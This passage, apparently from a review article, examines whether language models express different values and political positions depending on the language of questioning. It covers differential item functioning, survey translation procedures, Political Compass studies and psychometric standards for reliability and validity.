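Ability tests are the easier case because a maths problem has the same right answer in Swahili as in English. Anyone who doubts a translation can solve both versions and check. If a model does worse on all the Swahili items, the obvious conclusion is that it is worse at maths in Swahili, which is usually what the researcher wanted to know. A question about income differences has no right answer, so if a model agrees less in Spanish than in English, the researcher can't use an answer key to tell whether it should have agreed equally in both.

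On the knowledge test, difficulty rankings were also more similar across languages for science and medicine (average correlation 0.59) than for other subjects, such as business and the humanities (0.49). Value questions are more like these other subjects, so DIF may well be at least as common in them, although larger models might handle different languages more evenly.

### When the same model answers in both languages

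Survey researchers rarely have the same people answer in two languages. Bilinguals can, but they may remember their first answers and are not typical of either population. A model can answer every item in both languages, each time in a new conversation, so researchers can see the shift on each item directly, without matching respondents. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) used this approach in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* to attribute 57% of the movement between English and Spanish on the Political Compass economic axis to five items.

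The difficulty is in interpreting the shift. It is tempting to treat the model as its own perfect match and call every shift DIF, but a value prior can differ between languages, so the same model need not have the same position in both. For model m and item j, the shift is

d_mj = t_j + c_j + u_mj,

where t_j is the effect of the translation, c_j is a change in disposition that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from similar Spanish text, and u_mj is whatever is particular to this model. Averaging over many models gives t_j + c_j, but more models don't help to separate the two.

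Matching models by their score within each language doesn't show whether a shift common to all the items comes from the translation or from the models' politics, because the DIF test misses the shift in both cases. With people, a researcher could look for evidence outside the questionnaire, such as how they vote, but any model behaviour that might settle the question also takes place in English or in Spanish.

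The part of the shift that appears in only one model is more informative. If Qwen's answers to an item shift and Llama's don't, the translation alone is a less likely explanation, since both models read the same text. The translation could still be the cause, because two models may interpret the same word differently.

### The Multilingual European Value Survey

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested whether a model expresses the same opinions in every language, like a polyglot, or different ones, like a group of people who each speak one language. They assembled the Multilingual European Value Survey, which contains 142 questions from the European Values Study in English, Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Human translators produced all the versions for the original survey, so crude errors are less likely than with machine translation.

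The experiment used the 24 questions with five-point scales. Labat and colleagues asked each question in eight languages, with all 120 orders of the answer options, two types of option label and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question. They took the most probable option as the model's answer. More than thirty open-weight models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, answered the first ten questions. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time (chance would be 20%), and only those seven answered the other 14 questions.

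To measure the effect of language, Labat and colleagues used mutual information,

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

where H(R) is the uncertainty about the model's answer in bits and H(R | L) is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. With the answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, H(R) can be at most 1.58 bits. The table gives averages over the seven models for some of the statements.

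| Statement | Total uncertainty | Explained by language |
|---|---|---|
| You need a job to fully develop your talents | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| Same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 |
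| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 |

How consistently the models answered across languages therefore depended on the question. In every language, all seven models most often rejected the statement about men's right to jobs. On work and family duties, their answers often varied with the language. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the contrast, since it teaches models to avoid discrimination but probably does little to teach them whether work should come before leisure.

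Language has only a small absolute effect on answers about men's right to jobs, mainly because the models nearly always gave the same answer. It still explains about 38% of the small uncertainty in those answers, close to the 43% for the statement about talents. The statement about environmental threats is a better example of a question on which language matters little. Models answered it very inconsistently, but language explains only 15% of the inconsistency.

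These results look like DIF, but the study can't establish this because the 24 questions don't form a single scale on which to match the models, and careful translations may still differ in connotation. Five of the English questions mention British people or Great Britain. The German version presumably refers to Germans and Germany, so a model that answers those questions differently may just be responding to the change of country.

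Comparing models helps only a little in ruling out translation as the cause of different answers across languages. On the statement about talents, the most common answer of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was to agree in seven of the eight languages. The most common answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smallest of the seven models, was to agree in three languages, neutral in two and to disagree in three. A difference in translation could still explain this if Llama agrees strongly enough that a small shift doesn't change its most common answer, while Qwen is close to the boundary between agreeing and disagreeing.

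None of the seven was a base model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the order of the options explained 0.93 bits of uncertainty on the first ten questions and the language only 0.015. In the Instruct version, order explained 0.20 bits and language 0.24. The base model's values may still differ between languages, because recording only the top option hides any smaller effect of language. Averaging each option's probability over all 120 orders would be a fairer test.

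### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and then rate hypothetical people from short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same hypothetical people, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* recounts their best-known example, in which citizens of a nondemocratic country rated their own political influence higher than citizens of a democracy did, and the correction showed that difference to be spurious.

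A researcher could ask a model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far the government should go to reduce income differences. The researcher could then ask how far Ana, a fictional person who supports free school meals but wants to leave wages to the market, would want it to go. Suppose the model's own answer is 4 in English and 3 in Spanish. If its rating of Ana also falls, from 3 to 2, the model is to her left in both languages and has probably used lower numbers in Spanish for the same positions. If its rating of Ana stays at 3, the model has moved from her left in English to the same position as her in Spanish.

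The method needs two assumptions, which *Slipping anchor?* sets out and proposes ways to test. The first, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand a vignette as describing the same position. This brings back the circularity when the respondents are models, because someone has to translate the vignette too. The second, response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. A chat model may violate this assumption if it has learned to stay neutral about its own politics but not about the politics of the people in the vignettes.

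Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, tested the second assumption in people. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that in fact described them. A researcher could easily run a similar test on a model by taking its written opinion on redistribution, attributing it to Ana, and checking in a new conversation whether the model gives Ana the same rating it gave itself.

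Even when both assumptions hold, vignettes correct only for how the model uses the scale. If the Spanish income question contains a word that suggests coercion, and Ana's description doesn't, the model's own answer will fall while Ana's rating stays the same. The result would look exactly like a change in the model's position.

### Items with agreed answers

Questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, could also serve as anchors. If the model's answer to one of these changes with the language, a real change of values is unlikely to be the reason. The statement about men's right to jobs might also seem to qualify, because the models rejected it so consistently.

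Unfortunately, DIF also changes the answers to such items the least. If a translation lowers the log-odds of agreement by 1.35, as in the Spanish example, agreement falls from 50% to 21% on a divisive item but only from 99% to 96% on an agreed one. A researcher could easily miss the smaller change and wrongly conclude that the translation is harmless. Post-training may also have fixed the answers to these questions, so their stability doesn't carry over to less sensitive ones. Researchers can use agreed items to detect that a model has misunderstood the language or reversed the response scale, but not to place its opinions on a common scale.

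### Parallel rewordings

The most practical approach is to write several versions of each question in each language, and first measure how much answers vary between versions in the same language. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), studies that compare social bias across languages generally don't report this variation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and found that answers sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

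Suppose a model's average answer to the income question is 2.0 in English and 2.5 in Spanish, and that answers to different wordings within each language have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one wording per language, the standard error of the gap is 0.3√2, or 0.42, so a gap of 0.5 could easily be due to phrasing. With five wordings per language, the standard error falls to 0.19, and phrasing is unlikely to explain the gap.

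*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports what is probably the largest experiment of this kind. Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to as many as 105 short moral stories in six languages. They asked whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, varied the grammar of the question, and requested the answer as a sentence, as yes or no, or as a letter standing for a full statement.

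Much of the apparent disagreement came from the word "yes". After a negative question such as "Do you not agree?", a Japanese "yes" can confirm that the speaker does not agree. Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule to classify each reply by its opening yes or no, then compared the result with a separate model's reading of the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 31% of replies to negative questions and 3% of replies to plain ones. After a plain question, every model in every language leaned towards "no", by 11 percentage points on average, and the size of this lean depended on the combination of model and language. A questionnaire with only one yes/no wording per item could therefore show differential item functioning even where the judgment stayed the same.

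With the letter format, a model's judgments of the stories correlated at 0.88 on average between languages, while the judgments of different models in the same language correlated at 0.81. Huang and colleagues also subtracted each story's average over all the models in that language, which removes both t_j and c_j without having to separate them. Afterwards, in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest other profile belonged to the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. This is good evidence that some differences between models carry over from one language to another. The result can't show whether models as a group judge more harshly in Japanese than in English, because the subtraction removes that difference. Huang and colleagues also warn that recognising a model across languages does not prove that it has an internal state independent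 of language.

If a shift appears in every independently written Spanish version of a question, an unlucky word choice is not a plausible cause. The concept itself may still have different associations in Spanish, but Spanish-speaking users would get the different answer however they phrased the question. So for most practical purposes, it is reasonable to count the shift as part of the model's Spanish value prior.

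Rewordings also help compare Llama with an Indonesian derivative when both answer in Indonesian. If the derivative's answer differs from Llama's on only one of five wordings of the income question, local training has probably just changed how the derivative interprets a particular word. If its answers differ by a similar amount on all five wordings, and in the opposite direction on the reverse-keyed versions, the training has probably changed the model's position on redistribution.

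## Translation and the language of questioning

Rewording a Spanish question five times only helps if all five versions mean the same as the English question. Survey organisations have worked on this problem for decades, and the European Social Survey publishes its procedure in detail. Much of that procedure also works for studies of models, but some of it requires human respondents.

### How survey organisations translate a question

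The European Social Survey takes an "ask the same question" approach. One team finalizes the questionnaire in English, and each participating country then translates it. In *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, Dorer (2022) stresses that the translation must keep the original's measurement properties. A translated item is equivalent to the English one if it has the same loading and intercept, so that people with the same views give the same answer on average.

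A literal translation can change what a question measures. The English word "liberal" becomes *libéral* in French, but in French politics *libéral* usually means in favour of free markets. A left-wing American might agree that the country needs more liberal policies, while a left-wing French person would probably disagree with the same statement in French.

The survey follows TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a procedure that the survey methodologist Janet Harkness described in 2003. At least two translators, who live in the country and work into their mother tongue, first translate the questions independently. They then go through every question with a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work, and try to agree on a wording. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the result on people in the country and records its decisions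 so that later translators and analysts can see the reasons for them. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend the same sequence to survey researchers in general.

A team costs more, but a single translator has blind spots and regional habits, and may choose words that people write but never say. The European Social Survey also has specialists check a selection of the translated items before the pretest.

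Some translation problems come from the English wording. In *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)*, Dorer (2011) describes how teams in Switzerland and Poland translated a draft of the questionnaire into French and Polish before the English was final. If a phrase has no good French equivalent, rewriting the English is easier than repairing every translation later.

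Many studies of models rely on back-translation instead. A second translator, or a program, turns the Spanish text back into English, and the researcher compares the two English texts. This catches omissions and gross errors, but nobody has to judge the Spanish itself. *Libéral* comes back as "liberal", so the researcher sees nothing wrong. A good back-translator may also repair a clumsy sentence by guessing what it meant, and a good idiomatic translation can come back looking different from the original. According to Dorer's guidelines, the team approach is better than back-translation and no more expensive or complicated.

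Researchers who study models could do most of what TRAPD requires. They could hire two translators and a reviewer and publish the decisions, or reuse a survey organisation's existing translations, as Labat and colleagues did for the Multilingual European Value Survey. The European Social Survey's *ESS 2025 Questionnaire (Round 12)* (2026) is a good example of documentation. Its Swiss edition sets the English source and the notes for translators beside the final French, German and Italian. It also records that the short Portrait Values Questionnaire now has 20 items instead of 21, all of them reworded, so researchers should not compare a model's answers to the old version with people's answers to the new one.

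Pretesting has no obvious counterpart for language models. When the survey developed its eleventh round, interviewers in Austria, Hungary and the United Kingdom held cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question. A model can write such an explanation too, but it need not describe how the model arrived at its answer. A pretest in Jakarta would show that a translation works for Indonesians, but it wouldn't show that the translation works for Llama. The reviewers have the same limitation, since they know how a phrase sounds to people. The nearest equivalent is probably to give the model several independent translations, which can show that the wording affects its answers but not which version is right.

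Language models are also starting to help translate the questionnaires. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey in the United States, used a TRAPD committee for its Spanish translations up to 2024 and added language models to the process for 2026. When a model later answers such a survey, the questions may contain wording that a related model generated, which could make the translation appear better than it would with another model.

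### One questionnaire in English, Spanish and French

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave models several independent translations. They first put the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They asked each model all 62 propositions four times in each language at a temperature of 0.5, with a new conversation for every proposition and no persona. Of the 3,720 questions, 3,711 produced a usable answer.

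Researchers have reconstructed the website's unpublished scoring. Each answer earns a number of points on one of the axes, so the shift between Spanish and English on an axis is

Δ = (1/c) Σ_q (w_q,Spanish − w_q,English),

where w_q is the model's average number of points for proposition q, and c is 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social one. A positive shift means that the model is further right, or more authoritarian, in Spanish.

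All five models were economically left of centre in every language, and 14 of the 15 positions were on the libertarian side, the exception being GPT-3.5 in French. Switching from English to Spanish still moved a model by an average of 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis, about a tenth of the range that Levy Yeyati and colleagues observed across all models, languages and runs.

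To test whether a shift depended on a few propositions, they redrew the propositions at random 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the shift each time. Of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), 13 were robust, meaning that at least the middle 90% of the recalculated values lay on one side of zero. The table gives some of the shifts from English under three versions of the questionnaire.

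| Model, language and axis | Official translation | Machine translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French, economic | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, French, social | +4.18 | +3.49 | +3.82 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o, French, social | −2.41 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish, economic | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
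| Mistral Large, French, social | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |

GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the models, shifted the most when questioned in languages other than English, and its shift was to the right. Every robust shift in the other models was towards the left or the libertarian end. An audit of GPT-3.5 would therefore have been a bad guide to how GPT-5.2 behaves in French.

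The ranking of the models changed too. Five models make ten pairs, and in Spanish four of the ten reversed on each axis compared with English. In French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social one. If two rankings were unrelated, five of ten pairs would reverse on average. However, the order of the three OpenAI models on the economic axis in English was close to arbitrary, because their scores were between −5.65 and −5.71, while a single model's score varied by about 0.3 to 0.4 from run to run. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which went from the least left-wing model to the most left-wing, while the other four models stayed in the same order. GYROval's rankings stayed mostly the same after translation into Russian, perhaps because its models were further apart to begin with.

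Translation differences do not seem to explain most of the movement between English and Spanish. Five propositions account for 57% of the movement on the economic axis, and the top five on the social axis account for 38%. Some of these propositions do differ in substance between the two official versions. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had checked all 62 propositions for changes in meaning and flagged ten. Those ten contributed 17% of the economic movement and 22% of the social movement, not much more than their 16% share of the propositions. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust shift between the two languages.

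The researchers then retranslated the English questionnaire with DeepL. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 propositions differed from the official version. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the economic left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 to 1.19. Six other shifts became robust.

The shifts under the two sets of translations correlated at 0.94 or more, but with only five models, much of that correlation comes from GPT-3.5's huge shifts. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation on the economic axis falls from 0.94 to about 0.79 for Spanish and from above 0.98 to about 0.85 for French, which is still fair agreement. The official translators' choices evidently didn't create the general pattern, although both versions would share any problem that comes from the English, such as a concept with no close Spanish equivalent.

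### Rewording the English

For the paraphrases, DeepL translated each version into German and back, which changed 53 English propositions, 57 Spanish and 59 French. By the criterion above, 11 of the 13 robust shifts survived. GPT-3.5's move to the economic right in Spanish disappeared, as did a small social shift in GPT-5.2.

The English baseline also depends on how the questions are worded. Four of the five models moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the economic right when they answered an English questionnaire that had been translated into German and back. For most models, this shift was larger than the average shift from switching to Spanish.

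This probably explains why four models were robustly further left in Spanish than in English on economics with the paraphrased questionnaires, compared with one under the official wording. The English scores seem to have moved while the Spanish ones mostly stayed where they were, which suggests that the rewording did not expose a left-wing tendency in Spanish. The Spanish–French differences, which don't involve English, changed by only 0.4 points on average, while the Spanish–English ones changed by 1.3. This reading is tentative because Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, and the round trip may have altered the meaning of some propositions.

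Changing the whole test had a larger effect. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, another online test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were robustly further left on economics in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5's shift to the right disappeared. Only Mistral Large moved robustly left on both tests. Personas also changed the results. Qwen-2.5, which had no robust shifts by default on the first test, had some when it answered as a supporter of particular Argentine political movements.

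Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that a score is specific to a combination of model, language, wording and questionnaire. That seems right for exact scores. It is a little too pessimistic about the larger shifts, since most kept their direction after both retranslation and rewording, but a claim such as "this model is more left-wing in Spanish" still needs support from a second questionnaire.

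### Why studies disagree about the size of the effect

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) also used official translations of the Political Compass. Seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families answered in 14 languages, and each proposition was presented with 11 different instructions in turn, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both axes. English answers tended to be the most left-wing and libertarian. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers were often closer to the centre, and the smaller Aya model's Turkish answers placed it on the authoritarian right.

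Gurgurov and colleagues also found that larger models had more pairs of languages with significantly different scores. In the Aya family, the number of such pairs on the social axis rose from 28 of a possible 91 in the smaller model to 53 in the larger one. They suggest that larger models represent ideology with finer distinctions between languages. But they also describe the smaller model's positions as scattered over several quadrants and nearly all of the larger model's as tightly clustered, so more differences became significant even though the languages had moved closer together. This is probably because the larger model answers more consistently, which lets the test detect smaller gaps. A count of significant pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much language matters.

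Missing answers also complicate comparisons between languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer nearly 60 times as often in Russian as in English. But missing answers can't explain all the differences between languages, because the Qwen3 models almost always answered and their answers still differed.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested 15 models in far more languages. They used Google Translate to put the questionnaire into 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. In a separate test, the models answered in English but were assigned a nationality with phrases like "As a French citizen". On average, a model's results lay 3.15 points from its mean position when the language changed and 1.24 points when the nationality changed.

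Translation errors and poor comprehension must account for some of the average distance of 3.15. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every proposition, which Helwe and colleagues think may be a translation fault. Thai alone can't explain the gap. A model completed the test in about 24 languages on average. If the other 23 had a mean distance of 1.24, Thai would have to be 47 points away to raise the average to 3.15, but opposite corners of the chart are only 28 points apart. Milder faults in many languages could still raise the average.

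The average position across the models was (−3.1, −3.2) with nationalities in English and (−1.2, −1.9), much closer to the centre, with different languages. This is also suspicious, because random answers look moderate, so we would expect the same shift if the models misunderstood some of the translated propositions. Helwe and colleagues required each model to translate a text into the language and back before taking the test, but a model that can do this may still misread a proposition about economic policy.

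In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found that the language of questioning had almost no effect on the political opinions models expressed. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for consistency under rewording. Overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

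The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. Gurgurov and colleagues' outliers were languages like Turkish and Slovenian, and Helwe and colleagues included many languages with much less text online, whereas Weeber and colleagues chose five well-resourced Western European languages. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues used three of the same five and found large shifts. Both they and Weeber and colleagues tested GPT-3.5. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that it moved by more than four points on the Political Compass in French, while Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between languages only on the environment and the welfare state. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but their different questionnaires and analyses are more likely explanations.

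The Political Compass economic score uses only about 18 propositions, so a few unstable ones can change it a lot. They would matter less in a set of 239 statements. Weeber and colleagues also reduced each answer to agree or disagree. If a model answers "strongly agree" in English and "agree" in French, its position on the Political Compass changes, but its recorded answer in their data does not.

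The statistical tests also differ. Suppose French lowers a model's score by an average of 0.1 over 30 statements. The table shows how each approach would judge that shift, using made-up figures for the variation.

| What the test treats as noise | Standard deviation | Standard error | Shift divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different instructions (11 per language), as in Gurgurov and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.05√(2/11) = 0.021 | 4.7 |
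| Different shifts on different statements, as in Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2/√30 = 0.037 | 2.7 |
| Different answers to different statements, as in Weeber and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5√(2/30) = 0.129 | 0.8 |

A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance, before any correction for multiple tests. The first approach detects the shift easily, but it would also detect a single mistranslated statement, because the mistake recurs under all 11 instructions. The second, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues use, compares each statement with its own translation and is the best of the three. The third is Weeber and colleagues' test for individual policy issues. It treats the French and English statements as unrelated samples, so the large variation among statements hides a modest effect of language. Weeber and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against large differences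 between these languages on ordinary policy questions, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

Studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Gurgurov and colleagues found that answers were most left-wing in English, whereas the newer models in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study were further left in Spanish or French. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which covers over 30 languages, reports that among the European ones, English answers were slightly more conservative on economics and German answers more progressive.

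### Political training in English only

A model that expresses similar opinions in five languages could have learned them separately in each one. To test whether the opinions have a common source, Weeber and colleagues trained two models, Phi-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in English to lean left or right, then questioned them in all five languages.

The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos as training data. They showed each statement with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 examples. For a left-wing model, the preferred reply was to agree with the left-wing statements and disagree with the right-wing ones, so a model could not succeed just by agreeing more. They trained the models with LoRA and DPO, the preference-training algorithm used in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

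Opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's opinions on the welfare state. In a smaller check, the models wrote opinionated summaries about topics such as privatisation. Most summaries still leaned left, but those from the left-trained models leaned furthest left and those from the right-trained models leaned left the least, so the training affected the models' writing as well as their choice between "agree" and "disagree".

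This is strong evidence that a change in opinion can transfer from English to related languages. It says less about whether the opinions were equal to begin with. If training adds the same amount s in every language, then

(v_French + s) − (v_English + s) = v_French − v_English,

and any earlier gap survives. That makes the experiment compatible with Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results. A model can have different defaults in French and English and still respond to English training in both.

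If the transfer extends to Indonesian, Meta's English post-training will have influenced Llama's Indonesian answers even on topics where that training included no Indonesian examples. Results from five Western European languages can't establish that it does, and Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less training data to behave differently. Transfer was also less even in Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese news, where it was strongest between languages with similar scripts.

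### The language or the country?

A model can infer from a question in Hindi that the person asking is probably Indian. It may answer differently because it learned different opinions from Hindi text, or because it is adapting to an Indian user, much as it would if an English prompt mentioned India. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses a design that helps to separate these two explanations.

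Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to move abroad when ageing parents need support. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Prompts in English that named no country produced an average rating of 4.23. The table gives the averages over the three models for some other combinations of language and country.

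| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English only) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| All nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Once the prompt named the country, the language made almost no difference on average (3.74 and 3.71). Without a named country, the advice was less individualist in every local language than in English, and a Hindi prompt that didn't mention India had nearly the same effect as an English prompt that did. This suggests that the models use the language partly as a clue to where the user lives. But for China and Mexico, naming the country lowered the score by about half a point more than using the local language did.

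Individual models may differ. When the country was named, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. Jeripity Venkata treats these shifts as opposite mechanisms and describes GPT-5.4 as unaffected by language. The evidence for this is thin, since a standard correction for testing three models requires a p-value below 0.0167, and Claude's was 0.017 and Gemini's 0.034. GPT-5.4's shift of +0.09 is also not clearly different from Gemini's.

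The rating models' instructions named the user's country, so the models might have rated the same advice as more collectivist when told that it was for a Nigerian. Nigeria's results offer a check, because its prompts that named no country were the same English prompts as the baseline, which the raters scored as advice to an American. The averages were 4.17 and 4.23, so any such bias was small, at least for Nigeria. The raters might still score a reply in Hindi differently from the same reply in English. The study also relied on Google Translate for its prompts and used only ten dilemmas.

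These results seem to contradict Helwe and colleagues, who found that language mattered much more than nationality. The difference is partly explained by what each study measured. Helwe and colleagues' distances grow with any change in the answers, including changes caused by a bad translation. Jeripity Venkata's averages change only when answers shift consistently towards individualism or collectivism, so random errors largely cancel. The tasks also differ, since a forced answer to "As a French citizen" encourages role-play, while advice to someone from India requires adapting to a user. Neither study shows that language or country matters more in general.

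Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found a larger language effect with no nationality assigned. They gave 11 models scenarios, in eight languages, in which a government restricts a right. Most of the models endorsed the restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average on a five-point scale was 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Google Translate again produced the questions, and they were checked by back-translation, which could have missed a Hindi phrase that makes a restriction sound milder. The replies were translated into English before a model rated them, which avoids one problem with the advice study but adds another translation. Repeating the test in English with "I am from India" would show how much of the difference depends on asking in Hindi.

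A model that answers differently in another language has not necessarily adopted the views of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The judgments varied with the language, but the differences did not match those between countries in the surveys. The model's judgments fitted Western, wealthy countries best.

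The most useful way to compare Llama with an Indonesian derivative would be to question both models in Indonesian and in English, with and without mentioning Indonesia, using at least two independent translations. If the derivative differs from Llama only in Indonesian prompts that don't name a country, local training may have done little more than strengthen the link between the language and an Indonesian user. If it also differs in English prompts that don't name a country, the training has changed a default that doesn't depend on cues about Indonesia.

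## Current value evaluations against psychometric standards

Questioning Llama and an Indonesian derivative in two languages, with two translations and with and without naming a country, would produce many scores. Psychologists and educators have long had to decide when people should rely on such scores. Their main reference is *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), which three American bodies publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). AERA and NCME have been consulting their members on a revision.

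### What the standards require

The Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. It is therefore incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what the test is for. Anyone who uses a test in a new way has to supply evidence for the new use. Decades of research on the World Values Survey support some interpretations of people's answers, but a researcher who gives the survey to Llama has to supply new evidence for interpreting the model's answers.

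Few studies of models start by stating what their results will be used for. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring models' values and found that most serve to describe a model's value profile. A ministry could use a profile to choose a chatbot, a developer to check what local training changed, or a sociologist to simulate a survey, and each use needs different evidence. Didenko and colleagues are more careful with their own benchmark, GYROval, which they present only as a way to rank models.

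Developers who rely on expert judges should also report how they chose them and how much the judges agreed. Three experts reviewed GYROval's items and accepted 91 of the first batch, which then served as examples for generating the rest. The published materials give neither the criteria nor the level of agreement. For CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, five people checked each of the 1,696 questions, and at least four had to agree.

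The Standards treat fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. Researchers examine fairness across groups by testing for measurement invariance and differential item functioning (DIF), but few studies of models are large enough for these tests.

Refusals also make models harder to compare. In the European Social Survey study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large. The researchers dropped the eight questions that at least one model never answered, so that all models were compared on the same questions. This was reasonable, but most of the dropped questions concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, where models may well differ the most.

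A test also needs a norm group, a sample whose scores show whether a result is high or low. According to Buros, an American centre that reviews tests, this sample should match the intended test-takers in age, gender, ethnicity and other relevant respects. The right norm group for a language model is less obvious. Other models can show whether its score is unusual for a model, while a sample of Indonesians can show whether its answers are unusual in Indonesia. GYROval compares models with each other but has no Indonesian sample, so nobody knows whether choosing the emancipative option 70% of the time would be unusual there.

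### Thirty answers to one question

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements, so a researcher has to say what counts as a repeat. Asking a model the same question again mostly tests whether the software produces the same text. In GYROval, at a temperature of zero, the median model was about 99.5% consistent with itself. Changing the wording, or asking different questions about the same value, is a more useful test. Even then, high reliability doesn't rule out a systematic error such as a mistranslation.

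By Didenko and colleagues' count, only three of the fourteen instruments came with reliability statistics. Kovač and colleagues measured the stability of value rankings, Rozado reported how much scores varied relative to their average, and Nguyen and Ahmad compared noise with signal. The count may be slightly low, since Didenko and colleagues also mention Cronbach's alpha and other consistency statistics for some of the question banks. But alpha can be high because of response bias, and several instruments rely on an untested assumption that their results would be stable.

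Repeated sampling can also make a study look much more precise than it is. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each of 225 questions 30 times, which gives 6,750 answers per model. If a model chose the secular or emancipative option 65% of the time and the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 6,750) = 0.006.

The answers aren't independent, because a model that picks an option once will nearly always pick it again when asked the same question. Treating the 225 questions as the observations gives a standard error of 0.032, about 5.5 (√30) times as large as when every answer is treated as independent. Suppose a second model scores 69%, a gap of 4 points. The gap is almost five standard errors if every answer is independent, which looks conclusive, but only 0.9 if the questions are the observations. Comparing the models question by question would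 be somewhat more precise, since both answered the same questions, but the standard error would still be much larger than if every answer were independent.

The general correction is the design effect,

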